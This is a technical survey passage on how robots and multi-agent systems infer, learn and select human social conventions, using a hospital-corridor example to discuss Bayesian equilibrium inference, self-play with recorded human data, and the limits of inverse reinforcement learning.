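Bhatt and colleagues also ran ten trials in which a real person and a small wheeled robot swapped places. The robot computed a yield-left and a yield-right equilibrium in advance and measured the distance between each one and the person's path so far. Once the difference between the two distances passed a threshold, the robot followed the closer equilibrium. It identified the person's side and avoided a collision in every trial.

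This is modest evidence, because a method that fails one time in ten would still get through ten trials without a failure 35% of the time. The experimenters also told the person which side to yield to, so the trials show only that the robot can recognise a side someone has already settled on. People left to themselves may not settle on one early enough for the robot to recognise it.

### Acting before the belief settles

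A robot that commits to Left when its belief in Left is 0.73 will be wrong 27% of the time. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) lets the robot delay the decision. The paper's main example is a car approaching a pedestrian who may be heading for either side of the road. The driver could bet on the more likely side or stop and wait, but an experienced driver would slow down in a way that works for both cases, expecting to know more in a moment.

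The robot plans one path for each hypothesis and minimises the expected cost, weighting each path's cost by the probability of its hypothesis. Until a branching time, all the paths must use the same controls, because the robot can't yet tell which hypothesis is true. After that, the controls can differ by hypothesis. If the branching time is at the very start, the robot in effect acts on the likeliest hypothesis, and if it is at the end of the plan, the robot plans as if it will never learn which hypothesis is true.

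To estimate the branching time, the robot imagines the person following each hypothesis exactly and calculates when its uncertainty would be below a threshold under all of them. With two hypotheses, the threshold Peters and colleagues chose corresponds to a belief of about 0.96. In the corridor, starting from 0.5, the robot would reach this belief after four left drifts if the nurse is playing Left. If she is playing Right and every move is a drift one way or the other, three right drifts are enough. The robot would therefore plan to branch after the fourth drift.

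The hypotheses in this study are about where people want to go, whereas the 2020 method assumes everyone's goals are known and infers which equilibrium they are playing. Otherwise, both use Bayes' rule to update beliefs in the same way.

The tests again used simulations, this time of a jaywalking pedestrian and a car overtaking on a highway. Each used 70 starting states and five levels of how closely the simulated human kept to the predicted path. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed in fewer than 1% of runs. Contingency planning also scored better on the planning objective than assuming the uncertainty would never resolve, but this advantage depended on a good estimate of the branching time. In one run, early observations favoured the wrong hypothesis. The planner that committed to it hit the pedestrian, while the contingency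 planner avoided both the collision and excessive braking.

### When there is nothing yet to infer

All of these methods look for an equilibrium that the other party has already chosen, so they have nothing to find if the other party is also waiting to see what happens. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of self-driving cars from the same company blocking each other in narrow intersections and parking lots. Identical cars in mirror-image positions make identical choices, which fails when one has to wait while the other drives.

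Their controller keeps every acceptable equilibrium open and chooses during the encounter. Each vehicle has an "opinion" z, a number that is positive for one option and negative for the other. In the simplest version, it changes according to

dz₁/dt = −d·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ + γz₂))

The first term pulls vehicle 1's opinion back to neutral. The second pushes it in a direction that depends on both vehicles' current opinions. The controller estimates the other vehicle's opinion from how that vehicle moves. γ is +1 if the two should choose the same option, as in the corridor game, and −1 if they should take opposite roles. When ρ exceeds d/(2κ), the push is stronger than the pull near neutral, so even the smallest difference grows until both vehicles settle on compatible choices.

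In simulations of two vehicles in a narrow passage, with 100 runs for each pairing, vehicles committed to different equilibria never succeeded. Vehicles that gave way to whichever was nearer the bottleneck succeeded in 48% to 65% of runs against a committed vehicle and in 76% against each other. The opinion-based controller succeeded in every run with every type of partner. The guarantee covers only two agents choosing between two options, and it requires both to have the same understanding of which outcomes are acceptable.

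This solves the coordination problem but not the ward manager's problem. Two delivery robots with this controller would pass each other safely, but they would go Right as readily as Left. The full model lets a designer give each vehicle a prior bias, which could represent the manager's preference, though Qi and colleagues sample the biases at random in their tests.

### When the costs are wrong

Some mistakes about people's preferences do little harm. Peters and colleagues note that a robot may wrongly assume an approaching person doesn't mind which side they pass on. If the person does favour one side, perhaps for cultural reasons, the robot sees which one they choose and adapts.

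Other mistakes make the robot treat uninformative behavior as evidence. Suppose the nurse is drifting left because she is going to a storeroom on the left that the robot doesn't know about. She would drift left with probability 0.8 whichever side she means to pass on, so her drifts are not evidence of her intention, and the robot's belief should stay at 0.5. The robot still calculates 0.73 after one drift and 0.88 after two.

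*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) partly relaxes the assumption. The robot is still given everyone's destination, but it uses a Kalman filter to keep updating its estimates of each agent's maximum speed and preferred distance from others. The filter corrects each estimate in proportion to the error in the latest prediction. In 15 simulated rounds at a narrow doorway, a robot that used a standard pedestrian model collided in seven, while one that used AToM correctly predicted when to wait.

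Liao and colleagues then asked ten people with no experience of the robot to walk through a doorway 20 times each while the robot also needed to get through. The participants received no other instructions. All 200 rounds ended without a collision, but the researchers didn't test another method with these participants for comparison. One person always went first after round 5. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 and began giving way to the robot after round 15.

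If a system becomes too certain which equilibrium people want, it adapts slowly or not at all when they change their minds. If the nurse drifts left ten times and then switches to Right, she has to drift right eight times before the belief in Left falls below one half. A particle filter that has already dropped the Right equilibrium can't return to it. Peters and colleagues suggest modelling the chance that people switch, which would keep the other equilibria under consideration.

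### When the people have not agreed

The 2020 method assumes that humans settle on an equilibrium among themselves, through cues too subtle for a robot, and that the robot's job is to fit in. Suppose two nurses approach, and one drifts left while the other drifts right. The probability of this pair of drifts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under Left and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under Right. The robot's belief in Left is then 0.43, about what it would be with hardly any data. If the nurses do this five times, its belief in Right reaches 0.80. The robot has become fairly confident of a shared convention that doesn't exist, only because left drifts are weaker evidence than right drifts.

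Separate planners can disagree in the same way. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes a simulated chase in which the pursuer plans for the evader to turn right at a boundary, while the evader plans to turn left. The two plans belong to different valid equilibria.

People may also be reacting to the robot. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines this influence by having people meet a robot head-on in a hallway in five trials, each with a different navigation algorithm. If a nurse steps left because the robot seemed to be making room there, and the robot counts her step as independent evidence for Left, it is partly learning from its own behaviour.

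### When the right equilibrium is missing

Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their method can infer an equilibrium only if at least one of the starting strategies leads to it. If 2% of random starts lead to a particular equilibrium, 50 starts will miss it 36% of the time. MultiNash-PF improves the search, but Bhatt and colleagues note that minimising the summed cost may miss some equilibria. Contingency games use a fixed list of hypotheses that the designer provides.

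Omitting a candidate equilibrium is dangerous because the system's probabilities still add up to 1 over the candidates that remain. Suppose a nurse is pushing a bed that fills the corridor, and the ward's custom is for everyone else to wait in a doorway. The robot has only Left and Right on its list. The bed wobbles slightly to the left, which has probability 0.02 under Left and 0.005 under Right. The robot's belief in Left becomes 0.80, and it keeps left, into space the bed needs. Both hypotheses predicted the movement badly, but rescaling hides that. A system could detect the problem by also checking how well its best candidate predicts what people do. The check would give it a reason to slow down, but wouldn't show that it should wait in a doorway.

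## How much recorded human play is needed to learn a convention?

A robot can also learn a ward's convention before it meets anyone, from recordings of earlier encounters. Learning to act purely by imitation takes a lot of recordings. But the robot can learn most of what they would teach it, such as how to brake or get round a corner, through self-play, which means practising in simulation against copies of itself. It then needs the recordings only to learn which equilibrium to play, and a few examples may be enough for that.

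### Picking the equilibrium that fits the recordings

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed this division of labour in 2018. Their agent has an accurate simulator, which includes everyone's rewards, and a small dataset of situations paired with the actions others took. It then has to join a group that already follows a convention, and it will do badly if it has learned an incompatible one.

Ideally, the agent would list every equilibrium of the game and choose the one that makes the recorded actions most likely:

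π\* = the equilibrium π with the largest Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded pair of a situation s and the action a that agent i took in it. In the corridor game, a single recording of someone keeping left is enough to learn the convention, because it has probability 1 under (Left, Left), 1/2 under the coin toss and 0 under (Right, Right). If we didn't assume that people are playing an equilibrium, we could infer much less from the same recording, because it also fits someone who keeps left 60% of the time.

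The number of recordings needed depends on how many separate choices a convention contains. The ten kinds of encounter on the ward allow 1,024 collision-free conventions, but ten recordings are enough to identify the right one if each shows a different kind. If the recordings show the ten kinds at random, it takes about 29 on average to see them all.

In larger games, nobody can list all the equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore approximate the ideal with observationally augmented self-play. They train all the agents together in simulation, and each agent i tries to minimise

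Lᵢ = L_reward − λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

L_reward falls as the agent earns more reward with the other agents. The other term, weighted by λ, falls as the agent gets better at predicting the recorded actions. (The paper prints a plus sign in front of λ, which would penalise agents for matching the recordings.) If λ stays above zero, the agents may settle on behaviour that isn't an equilibrium of the original game, so the theory requires λ to shrink to zero during training. Shrinking λ made little difference in the experiments.

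### Why a few examples can be enough

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which training ends at that equilibrium. In the corridor game, the basin of (Left, Left) contains every starting policy that keeps left more than half the time. The recordings only need to move training into the right basin, from which self-play will reach the equilibrium. With pure imitation, the whole policy has to be learned from the recordings.

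Suppose a long corridor has three stretches, and two robots meet once in each. A robot gains 1 point for each stretch where they pass safely and loses 1.2 points whenever it changes sides between stretches. Changing sides loses more than a safe pass gains, so a robot's best response is to stay on whichever side its partner uses in at least two of the three stretches. If one robot starts with a random side in each stretch and the two then take turns responding to each other, they settle on the left with probability one half.

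Suppose a recording shows that people keep left in the first stretch, and the robot starts from that. It needs at least one more Left from two coin tosses, so the robots end up on the left three-quarters of the time. With recordings from two different stretches, they always end up on the left. A robot that could only imitate would need recordings from all three.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a general version of this under strict conditions. The players take turns making exact best responses, and the recordings come from a single equilibrium, A. The recordings affect only the starting policy, by replacing its action in each recorded situation with the recorded one. The game must also have Markov strategic complements, meaning that if one player switches to A's actions in more situations, the other's best response moves toward A, or at least not away from it.

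Under these conditions, any starting policy that would have led to A still does after recordings are added. If the number of situations is finite, there is also at least one situation whose recording makes a new starting policy lead to A. But the theorem doesn't identify that situation or give the number of recordings needed. The experiments also don't meet its conditions, because they use neural networks that learn in small steps and apply the imitation term throughout training.

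### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in three simulated games, always with artificial partners. They plotted the scores but didn't tabulate them, so the comparisons here are mostly qualitative.

In the traffic game, an agent gains 1 point for each destination it reaches and loses 5 points for hitting another agent. A newcomer joined nine agents who had already settled on one side of the road. Twenty recorded actions, two from each of ten agents, were enough for the newcomer to learn which side to use. It earned nearly as much as agents who had trained together, and more than a newcomer trained by self-play alone. Imitation alone didn't produce a good driver from the same data.

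In the language game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. If each landmark gets a different symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages, and agents from separate training runs did poorly together. Imitation was enough to train a new speaker, which only has to learn a symbol for each of the three landmarks. A listener also has to learn to navigate, and imitation alone scored too low to appear on the chart with fewer than 1,024 examples. Self-play with a relatively small number of examples did well. This supports the basin account, because imitation failed only where there was much more to learn than the convention.

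The third game was a stag hunt on an 8 × 8 grid. Stepping on a plant earns an agent 1, and stepping on the stag earns both agents 5, but only if they do it together. Self-play alone never found the hunting equilibrium. Self-play with a moderate number of recordings from hunters often found it, and the newcomer then earned more than agents who had trained together without recordings. To get hunters to record, though, Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards by hand, giving nothing for plants and 0.1 for reaching the stag alone.

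### Actions without their context

A recording that pairs actions with situations can be hard to get, because it should include everything the person took into account. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, give the example of a French driver in England, who can see that cars keep left but not what each driver is reacting to. Their method adds unpaired data like this, which record only actions. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the recorded actions from the agent's own, and the agent learns to make its actions harder to distinguish. This pushes the agent to use each action about as often as the group does.

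On the ward, knowing these frequencies can rule out most of the 1,024 conventions. If staff keep left in nine of the ten equally common kinds of encounter, only ten conventions fit, one for each possible exception. If they keep left in five, 252 fit. The frequencies don't show which kinds of encounter staff keep left in, so the method still needs some paired examples.

In one test, a speaker directed a partner to a fixed target neither had been told about. Tucker and colleagues gave their method 4,096 unpaired messages and between zero and six paired examples. With two to four pairs, it did significantly better than both observationally augmented self-play and imitation. Zero or one pair was too few to determine which message belonged to which situation. The method also did better in a lever-pulling game and an image-encoding task. In every test, at some number of paired examples, it matched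 the other methods given twice as many.

However, the thousands of unpaired messages also have to be collected, and they have to be representative. If the recorded actions come only from the morning shift, the discriminator will push the agent toward that shift's habits. Tucker and colleagues found in early development that too little unpaired data could worsen performance.

### A quarter of a million games of Hanabi

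Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, went the other way and used a great deal of data. They trained an imitation model on most of a collection of about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online platform. They then improved its play with search, which simulates how the game might continue after each possible action and estimates the action's value, Q. To keep the search from abandoning human conventions, they weight each action by how likely a human would be to choose it:

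P(a) ∝ π_human(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose the people in a corridor keep left 90% of the time, and the search wrongly estimates that going right is worth 0.1 more than going left. With λ = 0.1, the robot still keeps left 77% of the time. With λ = 0.02, it keeps left only 6% of the time, because a small λ gives the search more influence than the recordings.

Hu and colleagues used several values of λ to simulate players of different strengths, then trained an agent to play well with all of them while staying close to the human data. During real games, the agent searched again to avoid serious mistakes. Generating the simulated games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

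Hu and colleagues tested the agent with 56 volunteers of varying skill, who averaged 17.18 out of 25 with it and 14.54 with human experts they didn't know. A simpler agent, trained as a best response to the plain imitation model, scored 16.73, too close to tell which agent is better. The 14 volunteers who called themselves experts did better with human experts (23.14) than with the agent (19.29). Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, whereas the training games came from a site where fewer experts play. If so, even 240,000 games aren't enough to learn a convention well when most of them come from people who don't follow it.

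### How few examples are enough now

Recent work on driving needs far less human data, but self-play with none still goes wrong in ways that matter on a real road. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a 2026 project to train cars for Tartu, Estonia, the simulated cars ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on others to cooperate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation model on 200 nine-second clips of human driving, 30 minutes in total. They then trained a driver by self-play for the equivalent of 63 years, with a penalty for acting differently from the imitation model. The only other rewards were 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

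They tested the driver among replayed recordings of human traffic and counted the collisions it caused. For comparison, they trained SMART, a leading imitation method, on the same amounts of data.

| Human driving used | Imitation alone (SMART) | Self-play with imitation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% (no penalty) |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
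| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

Using more than 30 minutes of recorded human driving made no clear difference. In the same replayed traffic, drivers trained with the 30-minute model finished about 97% of their trips without an accident, the same as drivers trained by self-play alone. The 30-minute imitation model alone finished 37%. The drivers therefore got their basic competence from self-play. The recordings changed their style, making them keep larger gaps, yield at intersections, and take an average of 64 time steps per trip instead of 38.

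The 30 minutes don't include all the human data. Self-play also used the roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which come from 125 hours of traffic. With only ten scenes, the driver caused collisions in 14% of tests. The starting positions also put cars on the correct side of the road, so the clips didn't have to teach which side to drive on, the convention that most resembles Left or Right. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* describes a 2026 method, NOMAD, that uses such background information to adapt to a new city. It trains by self-play on the city's map, without recordings of how people drive there.

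The replayed cars also couldn't react to the driver, so the test is only a rough substitute for real traffic. In the 200 scenes where paths crossed most often, the collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

Conventions in Hanabi have been much harder to learn from little data. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, released 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them for two players, to see what researchers could do with a small dataset. Because testing with people is expensive, the agents are tested with stand-ins for human players, which Dizdarević and colleagues trained on over 100,000 two-player games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that such stand-ins are increasingly common and tests which individual conventions they preserve.

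Using the 1,858 games, self-play with an imitation penalty, essentially the method that worked for driving, scored 12.76, compared with 10.16 for self-play alone and 2.12 for imitation alone. An agent trained as a best response to the imitation model scored 19.41, and 22.59 when the imitation model had the full dataset. But off-belief learning, which builds up the meaning of hints in stages, starting from a partner who acts at random, scored 21.04 with no human games. A language model given a written description of the conventions instead of games scored 9.91.

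The Hanabi dataset contains about 120,000 moves and the driving clips contain 18,000 time steps, so dataset size probably doesn't explain the difference. The likelier explanation is that drivers use the same few habits all the time, while a Hanabi convention such as the 5 Save applies only to certain hands. Dizdarević and colleagues also describe the H-Group conventions as a collection of strategies that players mix and adapt, so there are many separate choices to learn.

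### When recordings fail to settle the convention

Pooling recordings from people who follow different conventions can make even the ideal method choose the worst equilibrium. Suppose 99 recordings show someone keeping left and one shows someone keeping right to avoid a wet patch. (Left, Left) gives the one recording a probability of 0, and (Right, Right) gives the other 99 a probability of 0, so both give the whole dataset a probability of 0. The ideal method therefore chooses the coin toss, the only equilibrium that can produce all 100 recordings. Allowing for occasional slips, as in the robot's calculation of the nurse's drifts, solves this problem. Observationally augmented self-play is also less sensitive to the odd recording, because the 99 recordings of keeping left still pull training into the basin of (Left, Left).

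Neither remedy helps if half the recordings come from a ward where people keep left and half from one where they keep right. The imitation term then pulls the agents toward using each side equally often, and which convention they learn depends on chance. The designer would have to know which ward each recording came from. Hu and colleagues raise a related concern, that observationally augmented self-play may not work well with a large pool of data from players of different skill levels.

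A recorded moment also doesn't help choose between conventions that prescribe the same action in it. A nurse walking alone down the middle of an empty corridor is equally likely whether the ward keeps left or right. If only 5% of recorded moments show an encounter, 20 moments chosen at random will include none 36% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 59 moments. Cornelisse and colleagues note that many scenes in their driving data involve no meaningful interaction, so they tested separately on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths.

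Conventions that self-play rarely reaches need more data because their basins of attraction are small. In the two-by-two stag hunt, the threshold for hunting is two-thirds, compared with one-half in the corridor, so the recordings have to move training further. Even with recordings of hunters, Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents didn't always learn to hunt.

Some human habits may not be equilibria of the simulated game. Cornelisse and colleagues' training reduces the value of a reward by 1% for each time step of delay, so arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53 and arriving after 38 is worth 0.68. A driver who could go faster without crashing would earn more by doing so. If the imitation penalty shrank to zero, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's theory requires, the drivers would probably speed up again. Cornelisse and colleagues keep the penalty's weight fixed at 0.075, so it acts as a preference reward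 derived from recordings, although the designers still choose its size by hand.

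## What can observed behaviour not reveal about what people want?

A robot can learn from recordings which side of the corridor people keep to, but not whether they would prefer that everyone kept to the other side. One way to infer what people want is to work backwards from what they do to the rewards that would make it sensible. In games with several equilibria, this method can't show whether people would prefer a different equilibrium from the one they are in, even with more recordings of the same kind.

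### From behaviour back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that observed behaviour maximises, or nearly maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea in machine learning to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists who study repeated choices use almost the same mathematics. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

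Inverse game theory applies the same approach to several people at once, looking for payoffs that would make their joint behaviour an equilibrium. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split this into one problem per player. For each player, they hold everyone else's behaviour fixed as observed and find a reward under which that player is doing as well as possible. The observed behaviour is then at least approximately an equilibrium of the inferred rewards. This method avoids computing an equilibrium, which can be very slow. But infinitely many games fit a single observed equilibrium, as Fu and colleagues point out, and some of these games differ in important ways.

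Suppose everyone on a ward keeps left. An observer learns that keeping left is at least as good as keeping right when the other person keeps left, but learns nothing about encounters with someone who keeps right, because there are none. The recordings are therefore consistent with a reward of 1 in every case except when both people keep right. Under that reward, both people keeping left is an equilibrium, but so is one keeping left while the other keeps right, since each gets 1 and neither can do better by switching. Two robots trained on this reward could therefore learn the second equilibrium and bump into each other.

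Freihaut and Ramponi, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such mistakes can cause large losses. They measure the loss as the most that any agent could gain, under the true rewards, by changing its own policy. For any algorithm that picks a non-constant reward from those that fit one observed equilibrium, there is a game in which this loss is of order 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the value today of a reward of 1 received one step later. In their example, the agents' first choice fixes their situation from then on, so a bad choice lowers their rewards at every later step. With γ = 0.99, the total loss is a hundred times the loss from one step.

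Freihaut and Ramponi would rule out such rewards by requiring the inferred game to keep every equilibrium of the true game, though they note that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. In the corridor, recordings from one ward that keeps left and another that keeps right would show that matching on either side is at least as good as bumping, but not which side people prefer.

### Different payoffs, same behaviour

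Take any game, and add to player i's payoff a term c that depends only on what the others do:

u′ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + c(a₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is player i's own action and a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. To choose between two actions x and y, the player compares their payoffs while the others' actions stay fixed:

u′ᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − u′ᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) = [uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) + c(a₋ᵢ)] − [uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) + c(a₋ᵢ)] = uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ)

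The extra term c cancels when the player compares their own actions against any fixed actions by the others, so it also cancels on average if the others choose at random. Every player therefore has the same best responses as before, and the game has the same Nash equilibria, pure and mixed. But the player's payoff at each equilibrium changes by the value of c there, so the player may now prefer a different equilibrium.

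In the corridor game, each player could get an extra 2 whenever the other keeps right. For example, both might be pushing trolleys that blow hot air out of the right-hand side, so anyone who keeps right blows it at the wall instead of at the person coming the other way.

| | Other keeps Left | Other keeps Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep Left** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Keep Right** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

The equilibria now have payoffs of 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 1. A player who alone switches away from (Left, Left) drops from 1 to 0, and one who alone switches away from (Right, Right) drops from 3 to 2. Each loses 1, as in the original game. If everyone in the ward keeps left, they will go on doing so, although they would all be better off on the right. Subtracting 2 instead of adding it would make them all prefer Left, again without changing what anyone does.

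This means that the preferred equilibrium cannot be inferred by assuming that people play best responses or a Nash equilibrium. It also cannot be inferred using the logit model, a common model of imperfect choice in which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(expected payoff/λ), where a larger λ means noisier choices. The extra term multiplies the exponentials for Left and Right by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to add up to 1. Risk dominance does not identify the preferred equilibrium either, because the product of losses is still 1 × 1 at both equilibria.

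Payoff dominance does change, since (Right, Right) is now better for both players. A ward that keeps left would be evidence against the extra 2 if people always reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but that is a strong assumption to make about a custom that nobody chose.

To break the tie, an observer needs to see someone choose between the equilibria. Suppose a robot stops, waits for a nurse to pick a side, and then matches her. Her choice now determines the robot's, so she gets 1 from either side in the original game, but 1 from Left and 3 from Right with the extra 2. A nurse also chooses between conventions when she asks to move to a ward that keeps right, or votes to change her own ward's rule. However, she may pick a side out of habit or move wards for the pay. The designer could also have people compare the two outcomes, or ask them directly which they want.

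The ward manager's preference is even harder to infer from behaviour in the corridor, because the staff's payoffs needn't include her wishes at all.

### What slips reveal

If people always keep left, their behaviour doesn't reveal how much worse keeping right would be. If they occasionally slip, how often they slip is a clue, because people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore study entropy-regularised games, in which each agent gets a bonus, weighted by λ, for choosing unpredictably. The agents then follow the logit model, and they are in a quantal response equilibrium when each one's choice probabilities are the logit response to the others'. In experiments with simple games, rewards inferred from such behaviour created no new pure equilibria and correlated much more closely with the true rewards.

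Freihaut and Ramponi also say that this regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, which would solve the selection problem. In the corridor game, that holds only when the agents choose very noisily. At λ = 0.25 there are three equilibria, in which both agents keep left 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. From λ = 0.5 upwards, only the 50% equilibrium remains, so neither the keep-left nor the keep-right convention survives.

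Slips are also rare where a convention is well established, which increases the number of samples needed. In Freihaut and Ramponi's analysis, the number required grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is a lower limit on how often people choose each action, so halving Δ multiplies the number by sixteen. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, add that regularisation alone doesn't guarantee identifiability, especially when rewards depend strongly on the players' combined actions. This applies to the corridor game, where rewards depend almost entirely on those combined actions.

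### When behaviour does identify rewards

Freihaut and Ramponi explain the difficulty by counting. A player's reward in the corridor game has four entries, one for each combination of the two players' actions. Watching her with one kind of partner shows only how she ranks Left and Right against that partner. Watching her with both left-keepers and right-keepers gives two such comparisons, but neither shows whether she prefers matching on the left or matching on the right, which is what determines her preferred equilibrium.

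Observing someone with partners who follow different conventions can still reveal something about which convention they prefer. Suppose a nurse values passing on the left at 1.2, passing on the right at 1 and bumping at 0, and follows the logit model with λ = 0.25. She picks the wrong side in 1.8% of encounters with people who keep right and in 0.8% of encounters with people who keep left. An observer would need to see about 2,000 encounters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Even then, the conclusion that she prefers Left could be wrong. If she also gets an extra 2 whenever the other person keeps right, her error rates stay the same, but passing on the right is now worth 3 to her and passing on the left is still worth 1.2.

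Longer games offer more to observe, because a player's action can change what happens next. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that watching a player with two partners can reveal her average reward for each action, up to a constant. The partners must lead her through sufficiently different sequences of situations but give her the same average rewards. To recover the reward for each combination of actions, they must also assume that it is the sum of a part that depends on her own action and a part that depends on her partner's. That assumption excludes the corridor game as written, because Left would beat Right by the same amount whichever side her partner is on, and she would have no reason to match.

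Economists often identify rewards by fixing some of them in advance. Rawat and Rust describe an anchor action, whose reward the researcher assumes is known in every situation. They warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. In the corridor, the natural assumption is that bumping is worth 0. In the version with hot air, bumping into someone who keeps right is worth 2, so a researcher who made that assumption would conclude that (Right, Right) is worth 1 when it is worth 3.

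Games with several equilibria also make estimation harder. To calculate how likely the data are under a proposed reward, a researcher must know which equilibrium people would play. Two-step methods, which go back to Hotz and Miller's 1993 work on individual choices, avoid this requirement by first estimating how often people choose each action and then looking for rewards that explain those frequencies. When these methods are applied to a game, the equilibrium is estimated from the data, so the data must come from only one equilibrium. If a researcher pools recordings from a ward where people keep left and one where they keep right, the estimated frequencies fit both people who care a great deal about matching and people who don't care at all.

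Some predictions are safe even when the reward is not identifiable, and Rawat and Rust cite several studies of which ones. In the corridor, the extra term doesn't affect predictions of how staff would behave if padded trolleys made bumping less unpleasant, but it determines whether we predict that they would be happier if everyone switched sides.

### Kindness or preference?

A nurse may keep left because she likes the left or because her colleague does. A robot should treat these cases differently, since in the second she may not care where the robot goes. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to tell them apart. In their model, each person i has an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which depends on the situation s and the person's own action aᵢ, and an altruism level wᵢ:

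Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + wᵢ · (average of the others' intrinsic rewards)

A selfish person has w = 0, someone who cares as much about others' average reward as about their own has w = 1, and someone who wants to harm others has a negative w.

In a single encounter, the altruistic part depends only on what the others do, so it is another term that behaviour cannot reveal. It becomes visible when an action affects what others can do next. For example, a cook who spends time passing an ingredient to a colleague gives up some of his own reward so that the colleague can earn more later.

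Even then, observing one group isn't enough, because an observer who overestimates a cook's altruism can often still explain the group's behaviour by also misjudging what the cook or his colleagues enjoy. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that a mistake that fits one group generally doesn't fit another. They prove that if each person appears in two groups that behave differently enough, the observer can determine everyone's altruism exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant. Forming such groups takes only one more person than a single group needs. The proof assumes that each reward leads to a unique quantal response equilibrium, which isn't true in games like the corridor.

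Their best method first estimates how people behave, then favours rewards that make that behaviour nearly optimal. In random three-player games, its altruism error was 0.024 with recordings from four groups and 0.352 with the same number of recordings from a single group. Guessing would give an expected error of 1.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom work each shift. Their method inferred rewards from recordings of all three pairs accurately enough to build an AI partner with any chosen level of altruism. An AI based on an older method, MAMQL, didn't help its partner more when they raised its intended altruism, and sometimes did harm. But MAMQL was given recordings of only one pair. When they limited their own method to one pair, it imitated the intended behaviour worse than MAMQL did, so the variety of pairs probably mattered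 more than the choice of method.

All of these agents were simulated. The model also assumes that people know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic toward everyone, which is doubtful on a ward where some people are friends.

### Stuck with a convention

People who dislike a convention can try to change it, but the first person to switch does worse until others follow. Suppose the ward keeps left and the payoffs include the extra 2 for hot air. A nurse who starts keeping right on her own gets 0 per encounter instead of 1. If her colleagues would follow after ten encounters, she would lose 10 points, then gain 2 per encounter and make up the loss after five more. If she expects nobody to follow, she has no reason to try, so she behaves just like someone who is happy with the custom.

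A robot that copies the custom makes it even harder to change, because the robot is one more participant keeping left and will not notice if the staff grow tired of the arrangement.

### People who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that people already know what works for them. A new nurse doesn't, and her early choices may be experiments or mistakes. Giles and Chan found in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) that such choices can be more informative than an expert's. In one example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows the buttons make no difference, so the expert's choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

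Giles and Chan also constructed four reward functions that all produce the same behaviour in a practised agent. Their program identified the true one with near certainty by observing a simulated agent as it learned.

The same idea could in principle reveal the extra term in the corridor. Suppose a new nurse judges each side by the average reward she has received there. In her first encounter she keeps left and bumps into someone who keeps right. In her second she keeps right and bumps into someone who keeps left. In the original game she has earned 0 on both sides, so she favours neither. With the extra 2, she has earned 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so she favours the left for a while, although she would be happiest if everyone kept right. An observer who knew how she learns could work out that the extra term exists, but one who took her for an expert would wrongly conclude that she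 wants everyone to keep left.

This works only if she doesn't consider what the other side would have earned her in the same encounter. If she does, the extra 2 cancels again. The evidence also disappears once she has settled into the ward's custom.

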